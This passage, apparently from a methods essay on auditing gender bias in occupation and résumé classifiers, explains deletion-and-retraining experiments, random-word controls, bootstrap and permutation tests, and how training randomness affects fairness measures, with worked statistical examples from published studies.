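If the classifier is retrained after each deletion, deleting either word alone changes nothing, because the other word takes on the full weight. An auditor who tested the words one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The same can happen without retraining if a neural network has learned to make the same prediction whether one or both words are present.

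In a 2019 test, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers on biographies without names, pronouns and titles. The gender gap that remained shows what a new classifier could learn from the rest of the text, not how much the original classifier had relied on "she". The original's gap could have come almost entirely from pronouns, and the new classifier could have recovered most of it from "women" and "husband".

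Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, illustrate the problem with a short film review that calls the film "great" and adds that the writer "really liked it". If "great" is deleted, "liked" still shows that the review is positive. They therefore delete the words that seem most important, retrain the model, rank the remaining words again, and repeat. Once "great" is gone, "liked" should rank highest and be deleted next. In one set of long medical texts, a standard ranking method looked no better than random choice until the researchers updated the ranking after each round.

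Redundancy also affects recent large language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from questions that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over guessing on MNLI, an older benchmark, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to avoid giveaways. Many MNLI questions have such giveaways. For example, a "not" or "never" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, and deleting the nouns leaves it in place.

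To test this explanation, the researchers collected new questions that no model could have seen, some in the style of MNLI and others without its best-known giveaways. When they deleted nouns, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style questions. When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their advantage on the other questions. Similarly, if a gap remains after an auditor deletes pronouns from biographies, the auditor could delete the suspected substitutes as well.

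### When the shortened text confuses the model

Models learn from complete texts, so a text with many words missing can be unlike anything in the training data. A model may then do badly because the input is strange, even if the missing words contained little information.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right 76.7% of the time on ordinary photographs, but only 0.5% of the time after they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a uniform colour. When they trained new classifiers on photographs damaged in the same way, these were right 63.5% of the time. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost, so the damage had destroyed much less information than the first result suggested.

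They also built a small artificial dataset with 16 measurements per example, of which only four were related to the answer. They deleted the 12 unrelated ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly anyway. With retraining, it didn't fall until they started to delete the four that mattered. (All 16 measurements shared some of the same noise, and a fitted model can use the unrelated ones to cancel it out, so removing them disrupts a model that depends on them.)

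Photographs are an extreme case because neighbouring pixels are often similar, and few auditors would delete 90% of a biography. Classifiers based on word counts should also handle deletions better than most. Any given word is missing from most biographies, so the training data already includes many without "knee". Pronouns are an exception because nearly every biography contains "she" or "he", so a classifier trained on the full text has had very few examples with neither.

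In neural text classifiers, the size of the drop depends partly on how researchers remove the words. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same random words in five ways: cutting them out, replacing them with a special blank token, setting their embeddings to zero, making the model's attention skip them, and averaging the model's predictions over likely replacements from another language model. On short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zeroed embeddings than with the blank token.

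Likely replacements often did more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though they keep the text natural. This may be because a word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning, as when "dull" replaces "great" in a film review.

A confused model can also strongly favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the language models in the noun experiment, normally gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the MNLI questions. Without nouns, it gave the same answer to 87%. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the preference by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest, the figure rose to 49%, so much of the apparent loss of information had been a shift towards one answer.

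A shift like this can make a biased occupation classifier look fairer. Suppose it recognises 70% of men surgeons and 50% of women surgeons, a gap of −20 percentage points. After the auditor deletes some words, the classifier labels almost everyone a professor and recognises only 7% of the men and 5% of the women. The gap has shrunk by 90%, to −2 points, but men surgeons are still 1.4 times as likely as women surgeons to be recognised. A smaller gap is therefore good evidence about the deleted words only if the classifier still classifies occupations well without them.

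### Should the auditor retrain the model?

Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar input, but the new model isn't the one that the company uses. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) make this objection in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge it, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted features were very probably useful to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, they accept that the features may have been either useless or redundant.

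Hase and colleagues point out that when a single trained model's prediction changes after words are deleted, the deletion undoubtedly caused the change. A model trained on such shortened texts would be a different model. They worry that a model's response to unfamiliar input may depend on accidents, such as the random numbers that training started from. They imagine training BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then replacing each word with the blank token. The model makes the same prediction for every blank, and nothing in the training data determined what that prediction should be. Most people who read that a word was "important" to a model would not expect its importance to depend on that prediction.

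Both groups suggest training the model to handle deleted words. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened texts and an average of 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues leave half of each training batch intact and blank out anywhere from none to all of the words in the other half. They then run a statistical test to check that a shortened text falls within the range of inputs the model was trained to handle. If the company uses a model trained in either way, an auditor can test it on texts with words deleted, without training a substitute. But this doesn't help if the company has already trained its model without this preparation.

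Replacing words avoids gaps in the text, but the new words add information of their own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the loss of real information from what they call spoofing, in which the replacement misleads the model. They studied the internal components of GPT-2, a small language model, rather than words. They compared setting a component's output to zero, a common way to switch it off, with setting it to the constant that did the least harm. Both remove all the information the component provided, because neither value depends on the input. But for the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much harm as zero, so most of that component's apparent importance came from the choice of zero.

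An auditor who replaces "husband" with "wife" adds new evidence in the same way. "Spouse" is more neutral, but it could have a weight of its own if people in some occupations use it more than others. Each procedure answers a slightly different question:

| Procedure | What the result describes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete words from the finished model's input | How this model responds to the shortened text | The text may be unlike anything it was trained on |
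| Delete words and retrain | What a new model can learn from the remaining text | It may use substitutes that the original ignored |
| Replace words with plausible ones | How this model responds to a different but natural text | The replacements may mislead it |

A company can find out whether deleting pronouns would make its next classifier fairer by retraining without them, but an auditor who wants to know why the current classifier rejected someone should test that classifier, preferably in more than one way.

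### Deleting 40,000 words from résumés

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) show how much depends on this choice in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms, with each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the firm had called them back. They asked how many words they would have to delete before a model could no longer distinguish women's résumés from men's, and whether a screening algorithm would still work afterwards.

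First, they paired each man, where possible, with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills and job titles, and experience within two years of his. This left 348,000 résumés, half of them women's. Matching makes it harder for a model to guess gender from a person's line of work.

They measured success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman's résumé a higher "woman" score than a randomly chosen man's. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model always scores the woman's résumé higher.

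Matching lowered the AUROC of a simple word-based model only from 0.88 to 0.85, so differences in recorded skills and experience explained little of its success. Removing names, contact details, a list of gendered words and hobbies brought it down to 0.75. The researchers then switched to BigBird, a neural network designed for long documents, which scored 0.82 on the same shortened résumés. They ranked words by how much each contributed to BigBird's predictions and deleted more and more of them:

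| Additional words deleted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

Deleting the first 100 words made almost no difference, although they were the most predictive. Many were probably rare. The top words for women included "hopper", "ballet" and "wellesley", and the top words for men included "eagle" and "scout". Each strongly indicates gender but appears in only a few résumés. A dictionary can also easily miss obvious words. The researchers had deleted "he" and "him" but not "his", which was still among the 20 best predictors of a man's résumé.

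After the extra deletions, Parasurama and Sedoc's BigBird model could barely recognise gender, with a final AUROC of 0.54. This doesn't show that the résumés were almost anonymous, because they deleted the words only from the test résumés and didn't retrain the model. They had also chosen the words because that particular model relied on them. A new model trained on the shortened résumés might find other clues. Leininger and colleagues used the more demanding design and trained their regression on résumés that they had already anonymised.

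The same caution applies to the loss in screening performance. The researchers trained a second model to predict from a résumé and the job details which applicants the firm would call back, then ran it on the shortened test résumés. Its performance didn't drop until they had deleted more than 10,000 words, enough to bring the gender model's AUROC down to about 0.7. When they deleted enough to hide gender almost completely, the screening model became "useless". They don't mention retraining this model either, so part of the drop may have come from unfamiliar text. A screening model trained on shortened résumés might do better. But it would still learn from the firms' past decisions, so a high score would mean that it agreed with recruiters, who may have been biased themselves.

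*Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, by contrast, retrained its models after masking up to 60 of the most predictive nouns, verbs and adjectives. Since 69% of the 8,992 letters were about men, a model that always answered "man" would be right 69% of the time. The paper therefore emphasised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for women and men, which is only 0.41 for that model.

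DistilBERT's score fell only from 0.577 to 0.550, and RoBERTa's from 0.553 to 0.550. Llama 2's fell from 0.561 to 0.408, while its accuracy rose from 61% to 69%. A model that answered "man" every time would get almost exactly 0.408 and 69%. Llama 2 had probably stopped distinguishing between the letters, so its large drop is poor evidence that the masked words were important. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* treats the drops in all three models as signs that they relied heavily on these cues, but the two smaller models' scores suggest that most of what little they could detect was still there after masking.

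### Noise in the norm scorer

Cheng and colleagues trained new norm scorers on the remaining words and did not change the occupation classifier, so their check avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. But a scorer trained on fewer words gives noisier scores, and noise weakens correlations, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the noise in two scores is random and unrelated, then

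$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose the true correlation between gendered language and the surgeon score is 0.387, and the surgeon score has no measurement error, so its reliability is 1. With a norm scorer whose reliability is 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.387 × √0.6, or 0.30. If deleting words cuts the reliability to 0.3, the observed correlation falls to 0.387 × √0.3, or 0.21. That is a drop of almost 30%, although the classifier treats gendered language exactly as before. (The formula is for ordinary Pearson correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations.)

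An auditor can estimate reliability by splitting the words of each biography into two random halves and scoring each half. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.43, the standard formula for combining two halves gives a reliability of 2 × 0.43/(1 + 0.43), or about 0.6, for the full biography. The drop in the norm scorers' accuracy, from 68% to 61%, suggests a loss of reliability but doesn't measure it.

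Attenuation affects ρ less directly than it affects the within-occupation correlations. If noise in the scorer shrinks all of those correlations by 30%, their order stays the same, so ρ does too.

Sampling noise can change this order. With 200 women in an occupation, chance alone typically moves $r_c$ by about 0.07. Two such occupations with true values of 0 and 0.10 would come out in the wrong order about 16% of the time. After shrinkage, their values are only 0.07 apart, and the chance of the wrong order rises to about 24%. With 10,000 women in each occupation, the wrong order would almost never occur.

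The attenuation formula also gives a rough estimate of how shrinking the $r_c$ values would affect ρ. Suppose the true values of $r_c$ have a standard deviation of 0.10 across occupations, and sampling error is about 0.03, as it would be with 1,100 women per occupation. The reliability of the $r_c$ values is then 0.0100/(0.0100 + 0.0009), or 0.92. Shrinking all the true values by 30% lowers the reliability to 0.85, which would reduce a ρ of 0.80 only to about 0.77. The true values would all have to shrink by about three-quarters to produce the actual drop for word counts, from 0.80 to 0.52.

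In this simple model, noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the real noise may not fit the model. Each occupation lost a different set of words, so the correlations may not have shrunk equally. And if a scorer gives "sports" the wrong weight, the same error applies to everyone, so a larger sample doesn't average it out.

### Comparing with random words

An auditor can estimate how much of a drop in the effect comes from deletion itself by deleting random words and measuring again. Hooker and colleagues showed the value of this comparison when they tested three standard methods for finding the most important pixels in a photograph. All three seemed to work before the classifier was retrained, because deleting the chosen pixels sharply reduced its accuracy. After retraining, deleting those pixels reduced accuracy no more than deleting random ones, and often less.

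For the norm scorer, the random words should be about as common as the real ones. Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so a purely random set would remove far less text than a set of common job words. The control could work like this:

1. Group all words by the number of biographies that contain them.
2. For each job word to be deleted, draw a random word from the same group that isn't a job word.
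3. Delete the random words, train new norm scorers and recalculate ρ.
4. Repeat this with, say, 200 different random sets.
5. Compare the result for the real job words with the 200 random results.

Suppose ρ is 0.80 with the full text and 0.52 without the job words. If 200 random deletions of words with similar frequency give values between 0.71 and 0.79, the job words matter more than those other words. None of the random deletions lowered ρ as much as deleting the job words did, so the p-value is about 1/201, or 0.005. If the random deletions instead give values around 0.53, losing that much text is enough to explain the drop.

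Cheng and colleagues deleted about 60% of the words in their check, so the remaining 40% can't supply an equally large random set for comparison. The auditor could instead delete only the strongest job words, perhaps a tenth of the vocabulary, and compare the effect with that of deleting as many random words from the rest.

Deleting matched random words may still remove less information about gender than deleting the job words. If the scorer predicts 66% of pronouns correctly after the random deletion but only 61% after the job words are deleted, the difference in ρ could come partly from extra noise. A second control would keep the original scorer and add random noise to its scores until it also predicts 61% correctly. If ρ then stays near 0.80, noise of this kind can't explain the drop. A paired bootstrap, which recalculates ρ before and after deletion on the same resampled biographies,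 would show how uncertain the difference is.

It also helps to check that the classifier still works after the auditor deletes words. Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, propose training a comparison model on data with shuffled labels, so that it learns only how common each answer is. If the real model does worse than this after deletion, they suspect a cause other than lost information, such as unfamiliar input. With the biographies, the comparison model would mostly answer "professor" and be right about 30% of the time. If the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% after deletion, it would be too damaged for its gender gap to mean much.

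Parasurama and Sedoc don't report a random-word control, which would be informative in their case. They deleted the most predictive words first, so the 40,000 deleted words must include many that are only weakly related to gender. If deleting 40,000 random words of similar frequency also brought the AUROC close to 0.54, the drop would mostly reflect how little of each résumé was left.

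## Does the effect survive a different sample?

Chance can produce an association in one set of biographies that would not appear in another. The most direct check is to collect new biographies and score them with the same models. An auditor without new data can resample the existing biographies instead, but the result depends heavily on what the auditor resamples.

### One occupation

Suppose the within-occupation correlation, $r_c$, is −0.20 among 200 women surgeons. The bootstrap estimates how precise that figure is:

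1. Draw 200 women at random from the 200, with replacement, keeping each woman's norm score and surgeon score together.
2. Recalculate $r_c$ for the new sample.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The remaining values form a 95% interval, here from roughly −0.33 to −0.06. The permutation test asks how often chance would give a correlation this strong if the two scores were unrelated:

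1. Leave the surgeon scores in place and shuffle the norm scores among the women.
2. Recalculate $r_c$.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count the results that are at least 0.20 in either direction.

About 45 of the 10,000 shuffles would reach 0.20, which gives a p-value of 0.0045. A million repetitions would make both answers more exact, but the sample would still include only 200 women.

A permutation test can mislead if the shuffling changes more than the auditor intends. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated a fair classifier that recognised 90% of the true cases in each of two groups of 200 people. One group had about 160 true cases and the other about 40, but shuffling the group labels gave each group about 100. The gap between the two groups' rates varies less with 100 cases in each group than with 160 and 40, so the observed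 gap looked more unusual than it was. As a result, the test found bias in 12% of the simulations instead of the intended 5%. Dividing each gap by its standard error reduced this to 4.9%.

To test the gender gap among surgeons, an auditor can also shuffle the gender labels among the surgeons only, which keeps the number of women surgeons the same.

### Resampling biographies or occupations

The auditor can resample either biographies or occupations to check the cross-occupation correlation, ρ. Drawing new biographies within each of the 28 occupations, then recalculating every $r_c$ and ρ, tests whether other people in the same jobs would show the same pattern. To test whether the pattern would extend to other jobs, the auditor can instead draw 28 occupations with replacement, keeping each one's share of women together with its $r_c$. A typical draw contains about 18 different occupations,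 some of them more than once.

The two intervals can differ greatly. With a million women in every occupation, the values of $r_c$ would hardly change between draws of biographies, so the interval from resampling biographies would shrink almost to a point. The interval from resampling occupations would stay wide because there would still be only 28 occupations.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, suggests basing the choice on whether the data are all the texts that matter or only a sample of them. A company that only ever classifies these 28 occupations can treat them as fixed, but a general claim that classifiers reward conformity to gender norms needs the wider interval.

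The significance tests that Cheng and colleagues ran on ρ treat the occupations as the sample, which suits their claim. They report p-values but no intervals. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate one. It converts the correlation to a scale on which sampling error is nearly the same whatever the true value. For BERT's ρ of 0.46,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.46}{0.54} = 0.497$$

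The standard error for 28 occupations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.06}{28-3}} = 0.206$$

The 1.06 is a standard adjustment for rank correlations. The interval on this scale is 0.497 ± 1.96 × 0.206, or 0.093 to 0.901. Converting the ends back to correlations gives 0.09 to 0.72.

BERT's result is therefore compatible with anything from almost no pattern across occupations to a strong one. The 0.85 for averaged embeddings has a much narrower interval, about 0.69 to 0.93. After job words are deleted, BERT's ρ is −0.04, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.35, so a moderate association is still possible.

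With 28 occupations, a study has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true ρ is at least about 0.52. When the sample is too small for the effect, a null result could mean either that there is no bias or that there is not enough data to detect it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about audits of language models.

### Leaving out one occupation at a time

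A single unusual occupation might cause a high ρ. To check, an auditor can remove each occupation in turn and recalculate ρ from the other 27.

The formula for a rank correlation limits how much this can change. For BERT's 0.46, the squared differences in rank must add up to about 1,973. Removing an occupation can't increase that sum, so, with 27 occupations left, ρ can't fall below

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 1973}{27 \times (27^2-1)} = 0.40$$

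This correlation would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. A single occupation could also be making the correlation look weaker. If the occupation with the smallest share of women had the highest $r_c$ of all 28, removing it would raise ρ to about 0.63.

Removing one occupation at a time doesn't help if several are similar. Physicians, surgeons and nurses share a lot of vocabulary, so the same quirk in the norm scorer could affect all three. An auditor could instead remove all the medical occupations together. The Fisher interval assumes 28 independent occupations, so it is probably somewhat too narrow. The occupations also weren't a random sample, since De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the 28 most frequent ones.

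### Comparing two results from the same data

For averaged embeddings, ρ was 0.85 with separate thresholds and 0.82 with separate classifiers. The intervals overlap almost completely, but this doesn't settle whether the difference is real, because both values come from the same occupations, biographies and norm scorer. If the data include occupations that fit the pattern unusually well, both values will be too high, and much of that error will cancel in the difference between them.

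Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two language models on the same questions, and the same algebra applies here:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B \times \text{correlation of the errors}}$$

The table applies it on Fisher's scale. A difference of more than 1.96 standard errors is significant at the 5% level.

| Correlation of the errors | 0.85 compared with 0.82 | BERT before and after deletion (0.46 and −0.04) |
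|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 standard errors | 1.8 standard errors |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.98 | 2.4 | 13 |

BERT's drop of 0.50 isn't quite significant if the errors are unrelated, but it clearly is if their correlation is 0.5. The difference between 0.85 and 0.82 would be significant only if the correlation were extremely high. The published results don't include this correlation, but a paired bootstrap takes it into account. The auditor draws one list of 28 occupations, calculates both values of ρ from that list, and records the difference. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

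In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case alleges a state has violated. They trained a second version with a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes. To test whether the penalty reduced the gap between two groups of documents in how often the model predicted a violation, they drew 10,000 resamples of the 1,000 test documents for each of seven articles and used the same resamples for both models.

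El Kacemi and colleagues also repeated the training with five random seeds (the numbers that determine its random choices). Zero fell within 28 of the 35 intervals for gender and 29 of the 35 for ethnicity, and the rest had no consistent direction. They conclude that the penalty did not reliably reduce the gaps.

If the two models had been equally biased in every comparison, only about two intervals in each set of 35 would have excluded zero, but seven did in one set and six in the other. The likely reason is that the bootstrap resampled only the documents, while models also vary between training runs. An interval can correctly show that two particular models differ without showing that the penalty caused the difference. For Article 6, on the right to a fair trial, the ethnicity gap shrank by 5.9 percentage points with one seed (interval 1.9 to 9.9). The interval excluded zero for only one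 of the other four seeds.

Five seeds are also too few for a standard significance test. If a method had no effect, results would be equally likely to improve or worsen on each seed, giving 32 equally likely patterns. All five seeds agree in two of them, so even perfect agreement gives a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625.

### A large effect with weak evidence

Cheng and colleagues also looked for biographies with pronouns such as "they" and "xe". Because "they" often refers to several people, they read a sample of 2,000 such biographies to find those about one person. Professor was the only occupation with more than 20 biographies. Here are the results for a word-count classifier with reweighting:

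| Professors | Number of biographies | $r_c$ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary pronouns | 21 | 0.36 | −0.10 to 0.69 |
| "She" | 10,677 | 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

The correlation of 0.36 for nonbinary professors is four times as large as the correlation of 0.09 for the women, but it isn't significant (p is about 0.11). The women's correlation is highly significant, although the norm score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking of their professor scores. A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so it doesn't measure either one alone. The same correlation of 0.36 would have been significant with 31 nonbinary professors.

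The 21 biographies are too few to rule out an effect on nonbinary professors, since the true correlation would have to be about 0.59 for an 80% chance of detecting it. They also don't show that the association is stronger for nonbinary people, because the interval includes 0.09.

For averaged embeddings, Cheng and colleagues mark a correlation of −0.01 among the 10,677 women as significant at the 1% level. The p-value should be about 0.3, so this is probably a mistake. The correlation would be negligible even if it were significant.

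### How much data does a claim of bias need?

Ethayarajh (2020) asked in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* how many examples it takes to establish a given bias. He imagined a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that match gender stereotypes. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for testing this, has 3,160 sentences.

Ethayarajh used Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. Unlike the bootstrap, it gives a guarantee for any sample size, provided that the examples are independent and the auditor knows the variance and the largest possible error. With equal numbers of stereotypical and other sentences, an observed gap of $\delta$ is enough for a claim of bias with 95% confidence if the number of sentences is at least

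$$n = \frac{(2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{4}{3}\delta)\,\ln 40}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of what each sentence contributes to the estimate. Ethayarajh used its maximum, 4. With that value, establishing a gap of 5 points (0.05) takes 11,903 sentences, about 3.8 times the size of WinoBias. By the same calculation, WinoBias is only large enough to establish gaps of 9.75 points or more.

The maximum variance of 4 is very pessimistic, because only a system that gets every sentence wrong would reach it. In this formula, each wrong answer counts as +2 or −2 and each correct answer as 0, so the variance is about four times the error rate. At an error rate of 25%, the variance would be about 1 and about 3,040 examples would be needed, so WinoBias would be just large enough. Ethayarajh's test also suggests that the bounds are cautious. With samples of only 100 examples from a different dataset,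 his 95% intervals contained the true value every time, though they only needed to contain it 95% of the time.

In January 2026, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, proposed using the required sample size as a measure of bias. If few people are enough to reveal a difference between two groups, the classifier is very biased. For error rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the number needed from each group is approximately

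$$N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}\right)^2$$

The values of $z$ depend on how strict the test is and how likely it should be to detect the difference. In the researchers' examples, the gap is always 10 percentage points:

| Error rate, first group | Error rate, second group | People needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 319 |
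| 10% | 20% | 213 |
| 0% | 10% | 42 |

The measure treats the same gap as more serious when errors are rare. That seems reasonable for the last row, where only one group has any errors, but it can also change which classifier looks worse. In face recognition data that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues analysed, one algorithm had a gap of 14.8 points between Asian women and men, and another had a gap of 12.9. The second counts as more biased (101 people instead of 154) because it made fewer errors overall.

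The formula gives about 145 people of each gender for surgeons in the 2019 biographies, where the word-based classifier recognised 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women.

Despite its name, the measure describes the size of a bias, not the strength of the evidence for it. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat the error rates as known. An auditor who estimates those rates from 30 people could get a small $N$ from a gap that is mostly due to chance, so $N$ needs its own uncertainty interval.

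### Biographies that belong together

The ordinary bootstrap treats biographies as independent, but ten biographies from one university department may follow the same template. If a classifier mislabels one, it will probably mislabel the others.

Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect. If each website contributes $B$ biographies and $k$ is the share of the variation that lies between websites, then

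$$\text{design effect} = 1 + k(B-1)$$

With ten biographies per website and $k = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9. The 10,677 women professors would provide as much information as about 5,600 unrelated ones, and intervals would be about 38% wider. A correlation of 0.09 would still be clearly significant, but a borderline result might no longer be.

The remedy is to resample whole websites, an approach known as the cluster bootstrap. In Anglin's simulations, people contributed about three texts each, and the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 92% of the time. With about 30 texts from each of 20 people, even the cluster bootstrap managed only 91.7%. A hierarchical bootstrap, which first draws people and then draws texts from each of them, reached 94.7%. (Both figures include a small correction that Anglin proposes for small samples.)

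The importance of clustering varies widely. Miller found that accounting for it tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only about 10% on another. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models on research ideas, reports that intervals became 11% to 27% wider when it resampled groups of related comparisons, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

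Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, had a problem closer to that of the 28 occupations. They analysed 37,707 responses from eight language models about the same 22 jobs and household tasks. When the models wrote scripts and stories instead of answering a direct question about who does a task, their responses shifted towards men by 0.72 on a scale from −2 to 2. They clustered the responses by task, which gave an interval from 0.34 to 1.10. The interval is wide for so many responses because there were only 22 tasks, but it is well above zero.

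### Many tests at once

An auditor who tests $r_c$ in all 28 occupations at the 5% level has a 76% chance of at least one false alarm if no association exists in any of them. The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections reduce this risk.

The 13 values of ρ that Cheng and colleagues report need a different approach because they share the same occupations and norm scorer. An auditor can shuffle the shares of women among the occupations, recalculate all 13 values from that shuffle, and record the largest. After repeating this many times, the auditor counts an observed ρ as significant if it exceeds 95% of the recorded values. This is less strict than dividing 0.05 by 13, because there are fewer independent chances of a false alarm when the 13 tests are closely related.

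Strict corrections also make tests miss real effects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases in language models, used a corrected significance threshold of about 0.001. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs of inputs, its tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 4 to 5 percentage points. The average bias it found was 3.4 points, so it probably missed others of similar size.

### Problems that more resampling can't fix

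Every resample comes from the original data, so none can include surgeons whose hospital pages don't introduce them in the form "[name] is a [job title]." To find out whether including them would change the effect, the auditor would have to collect new biographies from other kinds of pages.

Resampling also repeats errors of measurement. El Kacemi and colleagues had no record of applicants' gender, so they divided the documents by keywords. Their gender list includes "he" and "man" as well as "she" and "woman", so they compared 931 documents with gendered words to 69 without any. The bootstrap intervals for gender describe the uncertainty in that comparison, not in one between women and men. The researchers acknowledge that the keywords are an imperfect proxy.

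Resampling also doesn't remove a confounder, a third factor that affects both scores. In the earlier example of eight surgeons, specialty alone produced an $r_c$ of −0.76. With 8,000 women who showed the same pattern, $r_c$ would be about −0.75 and its interval roughly −0.76 to −0.74. The auditor could then be almost certain that the association was not due to chance, but specialty would still explain all of it.

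## Does the effect survive retraining and a different measure of gendered language?

Resampling the test biographies leaves the trained classifier and the norm scorer unchanged, so it can't show whether the result would hold if the company retrained the classifier or the auditor measured gendered language differently.

### Randomness in training

Retraining the simplest classifiers on the same data changes almost nothing. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and training should find it from any starting point. Neural networks have many good solutions, and the one that training reaches depends on random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

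Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated these two influences. They trained very small networks on US census data to predict whether people had high incomes. They measured fairness by averaging the gap between women and men in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. They trained 50 networks with everything random, 50 that differed only in their starting weights, and 50 that differed only in the order of the examples.

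Changing only the order of the training data produced about as much variation in the fairness score as changing everything, while changing only the starting weights produced little. Over the last 200 of 300 passes through the data, the scores of networks trained with the same order rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 for networks that shared only their starting weights. Overall performance varied much less than the fairness score.

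The last examples a network is trained on strongly influence its fairness score, and predictions for small groups shift most easily. Women with high incomes were the smallest group in the census data, and the share of them whose prediction changed during those passes was almost twice that of any other group. Women surgeons are also a small group in the biographies, so their within-occupation correlation, $r_c$, may be less stable than that of women nurses.

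Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating the variation with less compute by measuring fairness after many different passes of one training run. In their data, this gave nearly the same spread as 200 separate runs. This method is less promising for BERT, because researchers often train it on a new task for only about three passes.

### Twenty-five versions of BERT

BERT learns from a large body of general text before it is trained on biographies. This earlier stage, called pretraining, is also partly random. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated it 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the text.

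They used each of the 25 models to build five systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested the systems on 720 sentences about 60 occupations. Their measure of bias, which resembles the cross-occupation correlation ρ, compares how strongly a system links each occupation to one gender with that occupation's gender mix in US labour statistics.

All 25 models had about the same accuracy, 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points, but their bias correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. They were all tested on the same 60 occupations, so differences between samples can't explain this range. An auditor who had only one of these models could have reported almost no bias or a strong bias, and couldn't have told from its accuracy that the result depended on the model.

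This matters for the ρ of 0.46 that Cheng and colleagues found with BERT, because they report a single value for each fairness intervention. The range of 0.1 to 0.7 comes from a different task, so it isn't an interval for their result. The closest evidence from the biographies comes from Orgad and colleagues, who found that the correlation between the gender gap and the share of women typically varied by about 0.07 between training runs of RoBERTa. Those runs presumably all started from the same pretrained model, so they would miss the variation that Sellam and colleagues found. An auditor of one company's classifier can accept that limit if the company will keep using the same pretrained model, but a claim about BERT models in general requires testing several pretrained models.

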